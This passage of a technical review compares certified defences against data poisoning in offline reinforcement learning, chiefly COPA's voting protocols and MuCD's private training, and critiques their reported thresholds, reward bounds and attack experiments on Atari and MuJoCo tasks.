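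Wu and colleagues also counted how often the combined policy changes its action, but only in Highway. Averaged over the three algorithms and three partition numbers, PARL changes its action at 59% of steps, DPARL at 36% and TPARL at 25%. Clean reward follows the same order, with about 28 points for PARL, 22 for DPARL and 12 for TPARL. Wu and colleagues attribute TPARL's low reward to the window, which prevents the policy from changing its action often enough.

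This explanation is plausible, but the action counts alone do not establish it. A window reduces the number of changes in any environment, including one where the changes were unnecessary. Some of PARL's changes may also be harmless switches between two about equally good actions. The counts also do not correspond closely to reward across the algorithms. Under TPARL with 50 partitions, C51 changes its action more often than DQN (28.0% of the time against 26.1%) and earns less (10.61 points against 13.43). Freeway and Breakout have no action counts, so the case for continuity there is based on descriptions of the games and the rewards in the table above.

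Earlier votes can also lower the threshold, which explains why TPARL does worse than PARL on both measures in Highway. Suppose fifty subpolicies all agree that the car should steer left, then right, then left, then right. Under PARL, each of the four actions gets all fifty votes and has a threshold of 24 or 25. Under TPARL with a window of four states, left and right get 100 votes each. The tie-break order then picks the same action at every step, and the threshold is 0.

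DPARL should in principle avoid this by choosing a short window when earlier votes no longer apply. But it chooses the window with the largest average lead, and a large lead in earlier states doesn't mean the action is still right. The windows it chose differ little between environments, averaging about 2.7 states in Freeway, 2.4 in Breakout and 2.2 in Highway. In Breakout with 30 DQN subpolicies, DPARL's clean reward of 36.00 is close to the 38.05 of a fixed two-state window. In Highway, its reward of 23.55 is better than the fixed window's 19.16 but well below PARL's.

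DPARL is also slow. In Breakout, an episode of up to 1,000 steps takes 108 seconds with fifty DQN subpolicies, compared with 2 seconds for a single policy.

### Stability at the expense of reward

A threshold can be misleading without the reward, as in the two Breakout cases where TPARL has a higher threshold than PARL. With DQN and 30 partitions, TPARL raises the average threshold from 1.08 to 1.28 but lowers the clean reward from 58.65 to 13.50. With C51, it raises the threshold from 1.10 to 1.42 but lowers the reward from 51.80 to 13.55. TPARL would rank first by action stability in both cases, although its reward is about three quarters lower than PARL's even without an attack.

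The gain in protection is also small. For DQN, the threshold rises by an average of 0.20 trajectories, in a dataset of 209,049. Replacing one trajectory counts as 2 toward the threshold, so neither average is high enough to cover a single replacement.

With 50 partitions, TPARL has both a lower threshold and a lower reward than PARL for all three algorithms in Breakout, so a developer would have no reason to choose it. Wu and colleagues report average thresholds only for the four-state window, so it is unclear whether a shorter window would have given a better tradeoff between threshold and reward in Breakout.

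According to Wu and colleagues, temporal aggregation has the further benefit of reducing the variation in clean reward between runs, especially in Breakout. For DQN with 30 partitions, the standard deviation falls from 40.83 under PARL to 11.41 under TPARL. However, the average falls by a larger proportion, so the standard deviation grows from 70% of the average to 85%. With C51 it grows from 21% to 54%. Under DPARL it is 37% for DQN, which is better than under PARL, and 31% for C51, which is worse. A policy that misses the ball early in most runs will score similarly from run to run, but developers don't want that kind of stability.

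C51's lead in Highway may also come partly from repeating actions that it should have changed. Under TPARL with 30 partitions, C51 changes its action at 18% of steps, compared with 25% for DQN and 31% for QR-DQN. It has the highest threshold of the three, 4.31, and the lowest clean reward, 9.36. This explanation does not work under PARL, where C51 changes its action about as often as the others and still has the highest threshold.

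### Reward bounds with few values

The reward bounds avoid this problem, because a policy that scores badly without an attack cannot have a high bound. Wu and colleagues report that QR-DQN and C51 "almost invariably" have higher bounds than DQN, that TPARL and DPARL beat PARL only in Freeway, and that 50 partitions give higher bounds than 30. The order of the policies changes only slightly with the horizon. They plot these bounds against the poisoning size but don't give a table of values.

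The Atari curves can't differ much because the rewards are small. With fifty DQN subpolicies and PARL, the unpoisoned reward is 4 points over the 400 steps in Freeway and 2 points over the 75 steps in Breakout. COPA-SEARCH always includes the clean trajectory in its search, so the bound can't exceed this reward. If points come in whole numbers, the bound can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in Freeway and 0, 1 or 2 in Breakout.

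The poisoning sizes at which the bound drops are more informative. For example, two policies may both start with a bound of 2 points, with one guaranteed at least 1 point up to size 3 and the other up to size 9. The second has much stronger protection, although their bounds are equal at sizes 2 and 10. However, a Breakout curve that starts at 2 can drop at most twice, and one missed ball can determine the sizes at which it drops.

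The certified part of the game is also short. The same Breakout policy earns about 60 points on average over episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so the certificate covers roughly the first thirtieth of its score. In Freeway, the certificate covers 4 points, while the average score is 10.95.

Each reward bound comes from a single fixed start, whereas the action thresholds are averages over 20 random runs. In Highway, the unpoisoned reward of the fifty DQN subpolicies is 28.31 from the fixed start and averages 29.05 over 20 random runs. This difference is small, but a different start could still change the ranking of the algorithms.

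Of the three environments, Highway gives the most informative reward comparison, because its rewards are not limited to a few whole numbers and 30 steps make up a full episode. At large poisoning sizes, C51 has higher reward bounds in Highway than the other two algorithms, which Wu and colleagues link to C51's larger share of steps with high thresholds. These bounds are better evidence for C51 than its action thresholds are, because repeating the same action could raise the bounds only if the car also kept earning rewards. However, they come from only one set of trained subpolicies for each partition number.

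## The 2025 comparison of voting with private training

Wu and colleagues compared algorithms under a single certification method, but in 2025 Liu and colleagues tested MuCD alongside PARL, the simplest of COPA's protocols. They reported that MuCD's thresholds are about five times as large, and that a MuCD policy keeps at least half of its reward with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The factor of five applies only to the best-protected states, and most of the gap between the percentages comes from differences in dataset size. The noise levels in the paper seem too low to support MuCD's trajectory-level thresholds.

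### Games, data and baseline

Liu and colleagues trained DQN and C51 on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, and IQL on Half Cheetah, a simulated running task with continuous actions. Each dataset has 2 million transitions, divided into 976 trajectories for Freeway, 3,648 for Breakout and 2,000 for Half Cheetah. For each algorithm, they trained 50 policy instances at each of three noise levels σ, which were 1, 2 and 3 in Freeway and Half Cheetah, and 1, 1.5 and 2 in Breakout.

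The baseline is PARL with 50 partitions. Liu and colleagues left out TPARL and DPARL because they considered the three protocols' action thresholds in the 2022 results interchangeable. In those results, the protocols differ little in Freeway and PARL usually does better in Breakout, so leaving out the other two does not disadvantage COPA.

The table shows the trajectory-level results. The thresholds for MuCD use Rényi differential privacy, the variant that gives its best certificates.

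| Game, algorithm | Method | Clean reward | Average threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | PARL | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| | MuCD, σ = 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 37 |
| | MuCD, σ = 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| | MuCD, σ = 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 136 |
| Freeway, C51 | PARL | 16.4 | 9.7 | 10 |
| | MuCD, σ = 1 | 16.1 | 22.1 | 29 |
| | MuCD, σ = 2 | 15.3 | 37.8 | 59 |
| | MuCD, σ = 3 | 15.1 | 49.7 | 83 |
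| Breakout, DQN | PARL | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| | MuCD, σ = 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 98 |
| | MuCD, σ = 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
| | MuCD, σ = 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 117 |
| Breakout, C51 | PARL | 330.1 | 6.3 | 24 |
| | MuCD, σ = 1 | 369.0 | 3.9 | 100 |
| | MuCD, σ = 1.5 | 270.4 | 9.3 | 100 |
| | MuCD, σ = 2 | 102.7 | 21.7 | 120 |

Without noise, DQN earns 20.1 points in Freeway and 385.4 in Breakout, and C51 earns 21.3 and 389.3. Both defences therefore reduce the reward somewhat even before any attack.

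### Thresholds at equal clean reward

More noise raises MuCD's thresholds and lowers its reward, so MuCD could reach almost any threshold if reward did not matter. Liu and colleagues therefore compare PARL with MuCD at the middle noise level, where they consider the clean rewards comparable.

With DQN, MuCD and PARL earn similar scores. In Freeway, MuCD earns 16.6 points to PARL's 16.4, and its average threshold is 58.7, almost six times PARL's 10.1. In Breakout, MuCD earns 320.8 points to PARL's 325.7, and its average threshold is 7.6, one trajectory more than PARL's 6.6.

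For C51, the two methods' rewards match poorly, especially in Breakout, where MuCD earns 270.4 points and PARL earns 330.1. MuCD's threshold is higher there, at 9.3 against PARL's 6.3, but its reward is 18% lower. Linear interpolation between MuCD's results at σ = 1 and σ = 1.5 gives a threshold of about 6.0 at PARL's reward, slightly below PARL's threshold. The true curve may not be straight, but the data do not show an advantage for MuCD here. In Freeway, the closest match is at σ = 1, where MuCD earns 16.1 points and PARL earns 16.4. MuCD's threshold there is 22.1, or 2.3 times PARL's 9.7, compared with 3.9 times at the middle noise level.

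The factor of five in the abstract refers to the highest threshold in any state. At the middle noise level, MuCD's maximum is between four and six times PARL's in all four comparisons. In Breakout with DQN, the maximums are 99 for MuCD and 25 for PARL, but 25 is the highest value PARL can reach with 50 partitions, the number Liu and colleagues chose. They argue that the maximum matters because states with one clearly preferable action are typically critical moments. This may be true of some states, but subpolicies can also agree when the choice is easy and has little effect on the score.

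Another problem is that the results give only one clean reward for each noise level. MuCD trains separate policies against transition-level and trajectory-level attacks, and their clean rewards may differ. If the 16.6 points in Freeway belong to the transition-level policies, they do not show that the trajectory-level policies match PARL.

### Why the PARL results changed

PARL's results in this experiment differ greatly from those Wu and colleagues reported in 2022. With DQN and 50 partitions, its average threshold fell from 16.78 to 10.1 in Freeway and rose from 2.07 to 6.6 in Breakout. Clean reward rose in both games, from 10.95 to 16.4 in Freeway and from 60.25 to 325.7 in Breakout.

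The Freeway threshold is probably lower because the subpolicies had less data. Liu and colleagues say the baseline ran in the same setting, which suggests that its subpolicies shared the 976 trajectories. Each would then have had about 20, compared with about 2,440 in 2022. The C51 thresholds fit this explanation. They average 9.7 and reach at most 10, so the winning action must have had nearly the same lead at almost every step, for example 35 votes to 15. This would happen if about fifteen subpolicies had failed to learn and kept voting for the same wrong action.

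In Breakout, the threshold tripled even though each subpolicy had only about 73 trajectories, so less data cannot explain the increase. The new data may come from more skilled play, which would make it easier for the subpolicies to learn the same actions. Liu and colleagues also ran full episodes, whose default lengths are 2,000 steps in Freeway and 600 in Breakout, while Wu and colleagues stopped at 1,000 steps. Data, training and episode length all differed between the two studies, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of each.

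COPA is at a disadvantage on small datasets because it has to divide them, while MuCD does not. The experiment also tests three noise levels for MuCD but only one number of partitions for COPA. A fairer test would vary both and compare thresholds at the same reward. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* does part of this on the handwritten digits of MNIST, comparing private training with votes over 100, 150 and 200 partitions.

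### Seven percent and 0.008 percent

The most quoted result is the share of trajectories that an attacker can poison without halving the cumulative reward. Liu and colleagues give the figures as 7% and 0.008% in their abstract and on their conference slides. The exact figures are 7.17% and 0.008% in Freeway, and 2.05% and 0.0075% in Breakout.

The COPA percentages cannot refer to the same datasets as the MuCD ones. In a dataset of 976 trajectories, 0.008% is less than a tenth of a trajectory, and 0.0075% of 3,648 is about a quarter of one. They make sense for the datasets that Wu and colleagues used in 2022, which had 121,892 trajectories in Freeway and 209,049 in Breakout. Converting the percentages to counts gives a much smaller gap:

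| | MuCD | COPA | Ratio of percentages | Ratio of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 7.17% of 976 = 70 | 0.008% of 121,892 ≈ 10 | about 900 | about 7 |
| Breakout | 2.05% of 3,648 ≈ 75 | 0.0075% of 209,049 ≈ 16 | about 270 | about 5 |

In Freeway, the COPA dataset has 125 times as many trajectories as the one used for private training, which accounts for most of the factor of 900. If COPA had tolerated the same ten trajectories in a dataset of 976, the comparison would have been 7% for private training against 1% for COPA.

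Comparing counts of poisoned trajectories can also be misleading, because more data could raise MuCD's thresholds directly but raises COPA's ceiling only if the developer also adds partitions. If 7% of the data is poisoned, a batch of 32 contains 2.2 poisoned trajectories on average, regardless of the dataset's size. With the same batch size, noise and number of updates, MuCD would therefore tolerate about the same percentage of poisoned trajectories in a larger dataset, and so a much larger count. This could be a major advantage of private training, but learning from more data may take more updates, and showing the advantage would require running MuCD on a dataset as large as COPA's.

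The 50% drop is also measured on different rewards, since MuCD's is an average over full episodes and COPA's is the worst total in one short run. Liu and colleagues give COPA's maximum certifiable reward as 5 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout, so keeping half in Breakout means keeping one point. The abstract's limit, a drop of no more than 50%, allows this. The limit in the results section is less than 50%, which would require COPA to keep both points, since there is no score between one and two. The two requirements can differ by a single missed ball, so the factor of five in counts is only a rough comparison.

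### Whether the noise supports the thresholds

The trajectory-level thresholds seem too high for the stated amount of noise. For DQN in Freeway at σ = 2, the highest threshold is 66. After clipping, each trajectory in a batch can move an update by up to C, and the noise in each update has a standard deviation of 2C. If an attacker has changed 66 of the 976 trajectories, a batch of 32 contains 2.2 of them on average, and together they can move a single update by about 2.2C, or about 1.1 standard deviations of the noise.

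Even a unanimous vote of fifty instances guarantees a share of only 85.2%, which a shift of 1.05 standard deviations can push below one half in the worst case. A proof based only on clipping, sampling and noise therefore cannot rule out that the attack changes the majority after a single update.

Longer training lowers the limit. Over n updates, the attacker's total shift grows by a factor of n, while the noise grows only by the square root of n. One pass through the Freeway data takes about 31 updates, which lowers the limit from about 64 trajectories to about 11. With 1,000 updates, the limit is about 2. For comparison, PARL's highest threshold in the same game is 13.

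This is a rough calculation. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses a similar approximation on image data, treating sampling and noise together as Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q, where q is the sampling rate. The approximation is less accurate here because σ/q is only 61, compared with about 1,170 in that paper's CIFAR-10 experiments. The calculation also assumes that the batch size of 32 refers to whole trajectories. If each update used one trajectory on average, a threshold of 66 would be possible with fewer than about 1,000 updates.

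The same check does not rule out the transition-level thresholds, because altered transitions rarely enter a batch. The highest of these thresholds at σ = 2 is 186, which would remain possible after several hundred thousand updates.

The transition-level and trajectory-level thresholds are also suspiciously close in Breakout. For DQN at σ = 1.5, they average 7.9 transitions and 7.6 trajectories. The dataset contains about 550 times as many transitions as trajectories, so any given trajectory is about 550 times as likely to enter a batch as any given transition. With equal noise and a similar number of updates, the trajectory-level threshold should be far lower.

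Liu and colleagues also convert the Rényi guarantee to the ordinary (ε, δ) definition of differential privacy, which gives much lower thresholds. DQN's average falls from 58.7 to 0.7 in Freeway at σ = 2, and from 7.6 to 0.05 in Breakout at σ = 1.5. PARL has higher thresholds than MuCD in both cases. If both calculations are correct, a developer can use the larger result, but a factor of 84 in Freeway is a large loss for a conversion. Until someone recalculates the trajectory-level thresholds and states the number of updates, the experiment does not establish that private training certifies more than voting.

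### DQN and C51 change places

The ranking of algorithms also depends on the experiment. Under PARL with 50 partitions, C51 led DQN in 2022 by 0.04 in Freeway and 0.36 in Breakout. In the rerun, DQN leads by 0.4 in Freeway and 0.3 in Breakout. The certification method and the number of partitions are the same, so the reversal must come from the data, the training or chance. Liu and colleagues give no measure of spread for these averages, so chance could explain the reversal.

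Under private training, the ranking of DQN and C51 depends on the game. In Freeway, DQN has higher trajectory-level thresholds at every noise level, and its lead grows from 10.5 trajectories at σ = 1 to 52.7 at σ = 3. In Breakout, C51 has higher thresholds at every noise level, although Liu and colleagues describe the two algorithms as matching there. They attribute DQN's better overall results to its ability to adapt to noisy training.

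In Breakout, C51 has a higher threshold than DQN only when the two are compared at the same noise level. At σ = 2, C51's threshold is 21.7 and DQN's is 16.9, but C51 earns 102.7 points and DQN earns 268.4. Comparing them at the same reward reverses the order, because DQN tolerates more noise before its play deteriorates. C51 earns 270.4 points at σ = 1.5, with a threshold of 9.3, while DQN earns almost the same reward at σ = 2, with a threshold of 16.9. At σ = 1, where the noise does little harm to either algorithm, C51 is slightly ahead on both measures, with 369.0 points against 366.6 and a threshold of 3.9 against 3.2.

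DQN's lead over C51 in Freeway grows when the algorithms are compared at similar reward. DQN at σ = 3 earns 16.0 points with a threshold of 102.4, while C51 at σ = 1 earns 16.1 points with a threshold of 22.1. Even if the trajectory-level thresholds are too high, the comparison may still indicate which algorithm copes better with noise. But the order can also change with the privacy definition. In Freeway at σ = 2, C51 leads DQN by 1.7 to 0.7 under the ordinary definition, whereas DQN leads by 58.7 to 37.8 under the Rényi definition.

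The order of the environments is more stable. Freeway has higher average thresholds than Breakout in the 2022 experiment, in the rerun, and under MuCD wherever the two games share a noise level and Rényi accounting. Liu and colleagues conclude, as Wu and colleagues did, that Freeway supports more robust policies. But the size of the difference varies widely. DQN's PARL threshold in Freeway was eight times its threshold in Breakout in 2022 and only 1.5 times in the rerun. Ranking the games by highest threshold instead of average reverses their order in the rerun, where Breakout reaches 25 and Freeway 13.

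Liu and colleagues did not test QR-DQN, so no second experiment supports or contradicts its 2022 ranking.

### Half Cheetah

For Half Cheetah, Liu and colleagues report only reward bounds, because its actions are continuous. They test one algorithm, IQL, and compare MuCD with no other certificate, so the results can't be used to rank algorithms or certificates, but they do show how MuCD behaves where voting is impossible. IQL's average reward is 96.47 without noise, and 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at σ = 1, 2 and 3.

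At σ = 2, the reported bound is 48.76 (56% of the clean reward) with 200 of the 2,000 trajectories poisoned and 23.17 (27%) with 400 poisoned. Keeping more than half the reward with 10% of the data poisoned would be a better result than the 7% in Freeway. However, the bounds rely on the same trajectory-level training, and with 200 poisoned trajectories each batch contains an average of 3.2 of them, so the doubts about the noise apply here too.

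Liu and colleagues compared these bounds with the results of two actual attacks. One replaced the rewards in the chosen trajectories with random numbers between −1 and 1, and the other reversed the sign of every reward. For each attack, they estimated the average reward from 150 runs.

| Attack | Share of trajectories | Average reward | Lowest reward in any run | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
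| Random rewards | 10% | 79.73 | 76.52 | 48.76 |
| Random rewards | 20% | 75.94 | 71.96 | 23.17 |
| Reversed rewards | 10% | 68.49 | 61.33 | 48.76 |
| Reversed rewards | 20% | 60.97 | 56.39 | 23.17 |

The strongest attack reduced the policy's performance by 26 points, while the certificate allows a loss of up to 64. Both attacks change only rewards, and neither selects trajectories by their effect on training, so a better attack might do considerably more damage.

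### Work since MuCD

COPA and MuCD still appear to be the only frameworks that calculate certificates for deep offline reinforcement learning policies under general data poisoning. More recent work takes other approaches, and some of it could improve the comparison.

*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate a near-optimal policy when an attacker may arbitrarily change a fraction of the trajectories. The setting has more features than samples, but only a few features matter. Guarantees of this kind concern the distance between the learned policy and the best possible one. Liu and colleagues object to them because the best policy is unknown in practice, so a developer gets no number for a particular trained policy. Such guarantees would not give a threshold for DQN in Freeway to compare with COPA's.

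*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines which environments an attacker can exploit by changing rewards alone. Its theory covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of a set of features. Solving a convex optimisation problem shows whether an attacker can force a chosen policy with total changes to rewards that grow more slowly than the amount of training. If not, the environment is robust to that attack. The paper also builds linear approximations of more realistic environments and reports that the solutions accurately predict whether attacks succeed in the originals. A similar test on Freeway and Breakout could show whether Freeway is intrinsically robust, without relying on how often subpolicies agree. The test would not cover forged trajectories, because it considers only reward poisoning.

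*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a verification algorithm for training-time attacks that is both sound and complete, meaning that it never certifies a property that an attack can break and certifies every property that holds. COPA and MuCD are designed to be sound but not complete, which leaves a gap between their certificates and the actual breaking points. An exact method for offline reinforcement learning would remove this gap and let a study rank algorithms by the smallest attack that succeeds. However, exact verification usually takes much more computation as models grow, and a deep Q-network trained for thousands of updates would be hard to verify.

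*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* offers the most direct improvement to MuCD. For an attack of R changes, it examines all R + 1 splits between additions and removals and uses the weakest guarantee as the certificate. It also combines the privacy loss of many updates numerically, without first converting it to a single ε. In image classification experiments with σ = 3 and a batch size of 128, it reports better certified accuracy than earlier differential privacy certificates for classifiers. Since MuCD trains its transition-level policies with the same kind of noisy updates, the method should also apply to them, and a similar analysis of whole trajectories could resolve the doubts about the Freeway thresholds.

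*dataRLsec* (2026) describes a defence without a certificate. The defence trains a discriminator to compare the dataset with a small set of trajectories known to be clean, gives suspicious trajectories less weight, and then imitates the recorded actions. It needs clean reference data, a serious restriction that COPA and MuCD do not have.

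## Attack experiments and what they add to certified rankings

A certificate gives a lower bound on how much poisoned data it takes to make an algorithm fail, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. A study that both certifies and attacks the same algorithms can therefore sometimes rank them with certainty, but few poisoning experiments do both. Most attack experiments test algorithms such as CQL and IQL, which aren't on COPA's leaderboard, and their results don't give a consistent ranking.

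### The bracket around a breaking point

In this invented example, a study measures how many poisoned trajectories it takes to make each of three algorithms lose more than half of its clean reward.

| Algorithm | Certificate | Smallest successful attack | Range of the breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 60 | 16 to 60 |
| B | 9 | 45 | 10 to 45 |
| C | 5 | 14 | 6 to 14 |

A is certainly more robust than C, because A withstands every attack up to size 15 and C fails at size 14. It is unknown whether A is more robust than B. A has the higher certificate, but A's breaking point could be 20 and B's could be 40.

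A better attack on B could confirm that A is more robust. If one succeeded with 15 trajectories, B's range would shrink to 10 to 15, entirely below A's. A better attack on A would not settle the ranking, because even if A failed at 16, B might fail anywhere from 10 to 45. Attacks alone can therefore confirm a certified ranking but never reverse it. To prove that B is more robust than A, a study would also need a certificate for B at least as large as the smallest successful attack on A. A study seeking to confirm C51's certified lead over DQN in Highway should focus on attacking DQN.

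Most published tests fix the poisoning size and measure the reward. The worst reward an attack of that size can cause lies between the certified bound and the lowest reward measured under attack. If training is random, the measured reward must be averaged over enough training runs, since a single run may do poorly by chance.

### CROP and attacks on observations

Wu and colleagues built CROP to certify policies against an adversary who can shift every observation by a distance of up to ε while the agent acts. To certify single actions, CROP adds random noise to the observation many times, averages the resulting Q-values and takes the action with the highest average. A larger gap between the two highest averages gives protection against larger shifts.

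CROP's leaderboard covers Pong, Freeway, Highway and the pole-balancing task CartPole. Wu and colleagues plot each certified reward bound as a solid line and the reward under an actual attack as a dashed line, so readers can see the range between the two for each algorithm. COPA's leaderboard shows only certificates.

Wu and colleagues conclude that CROP's bounds are often tight, but this depends on which of its three reward bounds they use. The *expectation bound* takes the average reward of the noisy policy and subtracts

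(highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) · √(2/π) · ε√H / σ,

where σ is the noise level and H the horizon. If rewards run from 0 to 30 and ε√H/σ is 0.25, the subtraction is about 6 points for every algorithm. As with MuCD's reward bound, ranking algorithms this way only ranks them by how well they play with noise. The *percentile bound* uses the spread of the rewards. In the same example, it guarantees that the median reward under attack is at least the 40th percentile of the rewards without an attack. An algorithm that scores 16 in almost every noisy episode would therefore have a percentile bound of 16 but an expectation bound of only 10. The third bound comes from the tree search that COPA later adapted.

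The bound and the score under attack can also agree because the episode is too short for the agent to score many points. The search-based bounds for Pong and Freeway cover only 200 steps. COPA's fifty DQN subpolicies earned 4 points in 400 steps of Freeway, so if CROP's policies score at a similar rate, the bound and the score under attack can each take only about three values.

Plotting attack results beside certified bounds would be just as useful for poisoned data, because it would help distinguish a fragile algorithm from one whose certificate is loose. In CROP, Wu and colleagues find that the best noise level depends on the algorithm and the environment, and their leaderboard has a separate column for each level. A leaderboard for poisoned data likewise needs separate columns for each number of partitions in COPA and each noise level in MuCD.

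The same search can be tight for CROP but loose for COPA. CROP's adversary chooses a new shift at every step, so it can change the action at one step and make a different change at the next. A poisoner has to produce all the changes with one dataset, and COPA's search includes combinations of changes that perhaps no single dataset could produce.

Attack tests also take much less compute for CROP, because the policy is already trained and each test runs for one episode. A poisoner has to retrain the policy to see what an attack does. COPA's partitions limit this retraining to the subpolicies whose data changed, which is at most ten of fifty when ten trajectories are inserted.

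CROP's ranking of algorithms does not apply to poisoned data either. On Freeway, RadialRL (Oikarinen et al.) has the highest certificates. It trains a policy to resist small changes in its observations, but such a policy could still learn the wrong behaviour from forged trajectories.

### Both ends of the bracket for IQL

MuCD's appendix gives both a certified lower bound and an attack result for poisoned data, but only for IQL on Half Cheetah at one noise level. The clean reward is 87.0. With 10% of the trajectories poisoned, the results of Liu and colleagues put the worst average reward between the certified bound of 48.76 and the 68.49 measured under reversed rewards, the more damaging of their two attacks. With 20% poisoned, the range widens from about 20 points to about 38, running from 23.17 to 60.97.

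Sampling error contributes little to these widths, because the 95% confidence intervals for the attacked rewards extend less than one point either way. The range widens because doubling the amount of poison lowers the certified bound by 26 points but the attacked reward by only 8.

If the property is keeping half of the clean reward, or 43.5 points, the attacks in the appendix set no upper bound on the breaking point, because none pushed the average below that level. If the property is keeping three quarters, or 65.25 points, reversing the rewards breaks it at 400 trajectories but not at 200.

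An attack would have to push another algorithm's average reward on the same task below 48.76 to prove that algorithm less robust than this version of IQL at 10%. That comparison would also depend on MuCD's trajectory-level certificates, which the stated noise may not support. The appendix reports no attacks on IQL trained without noise, so the results don't show how much of the resistance comes from MuCD and how much from IQL.

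Reward attacks may be a mild test for offline algorithms. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which certain biases unintentionally made offline learning more robust to corrupted rewards.

### Attacks on CQL, BCQ, BEAR and IQL

Zhou and colleagues test their attack on four algorithms by removing rare passages from the data. Besides CQL, these are BEAR and BCQ, which keep the learned policy close to the recorded actions, and behaviour cloning (BC), which imitates them. With 1% of the data changed, the losses are large and similar across algorithms: 84% to 91% on the simulated walking robot Walker2D, 88% to 90% on the one-legged Hopper, 81% to 88% on Half Cheetah, and 67% to 71% in the driving simulator Carla.

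BEAR keeps the smallest share of its reward in three environments and is almost level with BCQ for last place on Hopper. Settings within one algorithm matter about as much as the choice of algorithm. When CQL learns from five-step returns instead of one-step returns, its reward loss on Walker2D rises from 86% to 91%, the same as BEAR's.

The ranking also depends on the measure. BC loses 86% of its reward on Walker2D and 89% on Hopper, about as much as the other algorithms. But by remaining reward, it comes last on Walker2D with 107 points and first on Hopper with 384, mainly because its clean rewards were 744 and 3,450.

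In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) replace BC with IQL and test each algorithm on Walker2D at seven settings, which appear to trade the share of data changed against the size of each change. The table gives the losses at the most damaging, middle and least damaging settings, averaged over five training seeds. The last column gives the loss from random noise at the most damaging setting.

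| Algorithm | Clean reward | Most damaging | Middle | Least damaging | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 81.7% | 69.8% | 27.6% | 15.2% |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 82.5% | 57.9% | 20.2% | 7.8% |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 85.1% | 60.1% | 19.8% | 8.6% |
| IQL | 1,779 | 32.7% | 26.1% | 14.2% | 1.9% |

IQL loses the smallest share at all seven settings, while the order of the other three algorithms varies. BEAR loses the most at the most damaging setting, as it does in Zhou and colleagues' Walker2D test, but CQL loses the most at the middle and least damaging settings.

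IQL's advantage is hard to interpret because its clean reward is less than half of CQL's, and a policy that has learned less has less reward to lose. IQL has the highest remaining reward at the most damaging setting, with 1,197 points against 681 for CQL, but the lowest at the least damaging setting, with 1,527 against 2,693. A developer who expects a mild attack would therefore do better with CQL, even though it loses twice as large a share of its reward.

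### Corrupted datasets

Other experiments corrupt a much larger share of the data, usually to test a repair or a new training method. Liu, Yang and colleagues, a different group from MuCD's, corrupted 30% of the data and trained five algorithms: CQL; IQL; RIQL, a robust version of IQL; Decision Transformer (DT), which predicts actions from the preceding sequence; and RDT, a robust version of DT. They corrupted either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together, using random noise or adversarial noise computed to lower a trained value function's estimates. The table shows the algorithms' average scores on Half Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, without any repair of the data.

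| Corruption | CQL | IQL | RIQL | DT | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, random | 37.1 | 28.1 | 22.7 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| States, adversarial | 43.6 | 36.8 | 28.1 | 35.4 | 44.0 |
| All elements, random | 0.3 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 |
| All elements, adversarial | 0.3 | 41.0 | 31.4 | 48.6 | 52.5 |

RDT has the highest average in every row, but CQL's rank depends on which parts of the data are corrupted. CQL beats IQL when only the states are corrupted, and nearly matches RDT when that corruption is adversarial. When actions and rewards are corrupted too, CQL learns almost nothing. Although RIQL is meant for corrupted data, it scores below ordinary IQL in all four rows.

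The order changes again on other tasks. On Relocate, a task for a robotic hand, DT scores 54.5 and RDT 4.7 under adversarial corruption of all elements. Each score is an average of four training runs, and for some scores the results vary widely between runs. RDT's score of 55.2 on Hopper with adversarially corrupted states has a standard deviation of 28.3.

The results tables don't include scores from training on clean data, so readers can't calculate how much corruption lowered each algorithm's score. This matters most for CQL, which scores about zero on the robotic hand tasks, whose datasets are cut to 1% of their size. After Liu, Yang and colleagues repaired the data, IQL's score on a door-opening task rose from 46.6 to 63.3 under random state corruption, but CQL's stayed at about zero. CQL probably can't learn these tasks from so little data, so its score doesn't measure its robustness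 to corruption.

*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) reduces this problem by choosing two tasks on which the compared methods do well with clean data. It replaces 20%, 30% or 40% of the recorded actions with random ones. When a robot arm moves a cube, the paper's own method, DriftQL, does best at every level. When a robot navigates a maze, an existing method called ReBRAC does better than DriftQL at the lower levels, but DriftQL does best at 40%, so the order of the two methods on this task depends on the level tested.

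Changing how an algorithm trains can also change its robustness. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) trains IQL so that small changes to the network's weights do little harm. On Half Cheetah, this version beats ordinary IQL at every tested level of random observation corruption. The paper also trains RIQL this way, and reducing the batch size from 256 to 2 lowers its score from 33.7 to 9.7, although results at very small batch sizes vary widely. That drop is larger than any gap between IQL and RIQL in the table above.

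### Weak attacks and tuned attacks

A weak attack makes every algorithm look robust, but to different degrees, so it can rank them differently than a strong attack does. In Qiu and colleagues' results, random noise at the most damaging setting reduces BEAR's performance by 8.6% and CQL's by 15.2%, so BEAR looks more robust. Their strongest attack at that setting reduces BEAR's performance by 85.1% and CQL's by 81.7%, which reverses the order.

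A generally strong attack may not be the strongest against a particular algorithm. Qiu and colleagues write that their attack outperforms an earlier one in all configurations, but at the second setting theirs leaves CQL with 924 points and the earlier one leaves it with 859. Using the more damaging attack for each algorithm raises CQL's loss at that setting from 75.1% to 76.9%, which moves CQL from just ahead of BEAR (76.4%) to just behind it.

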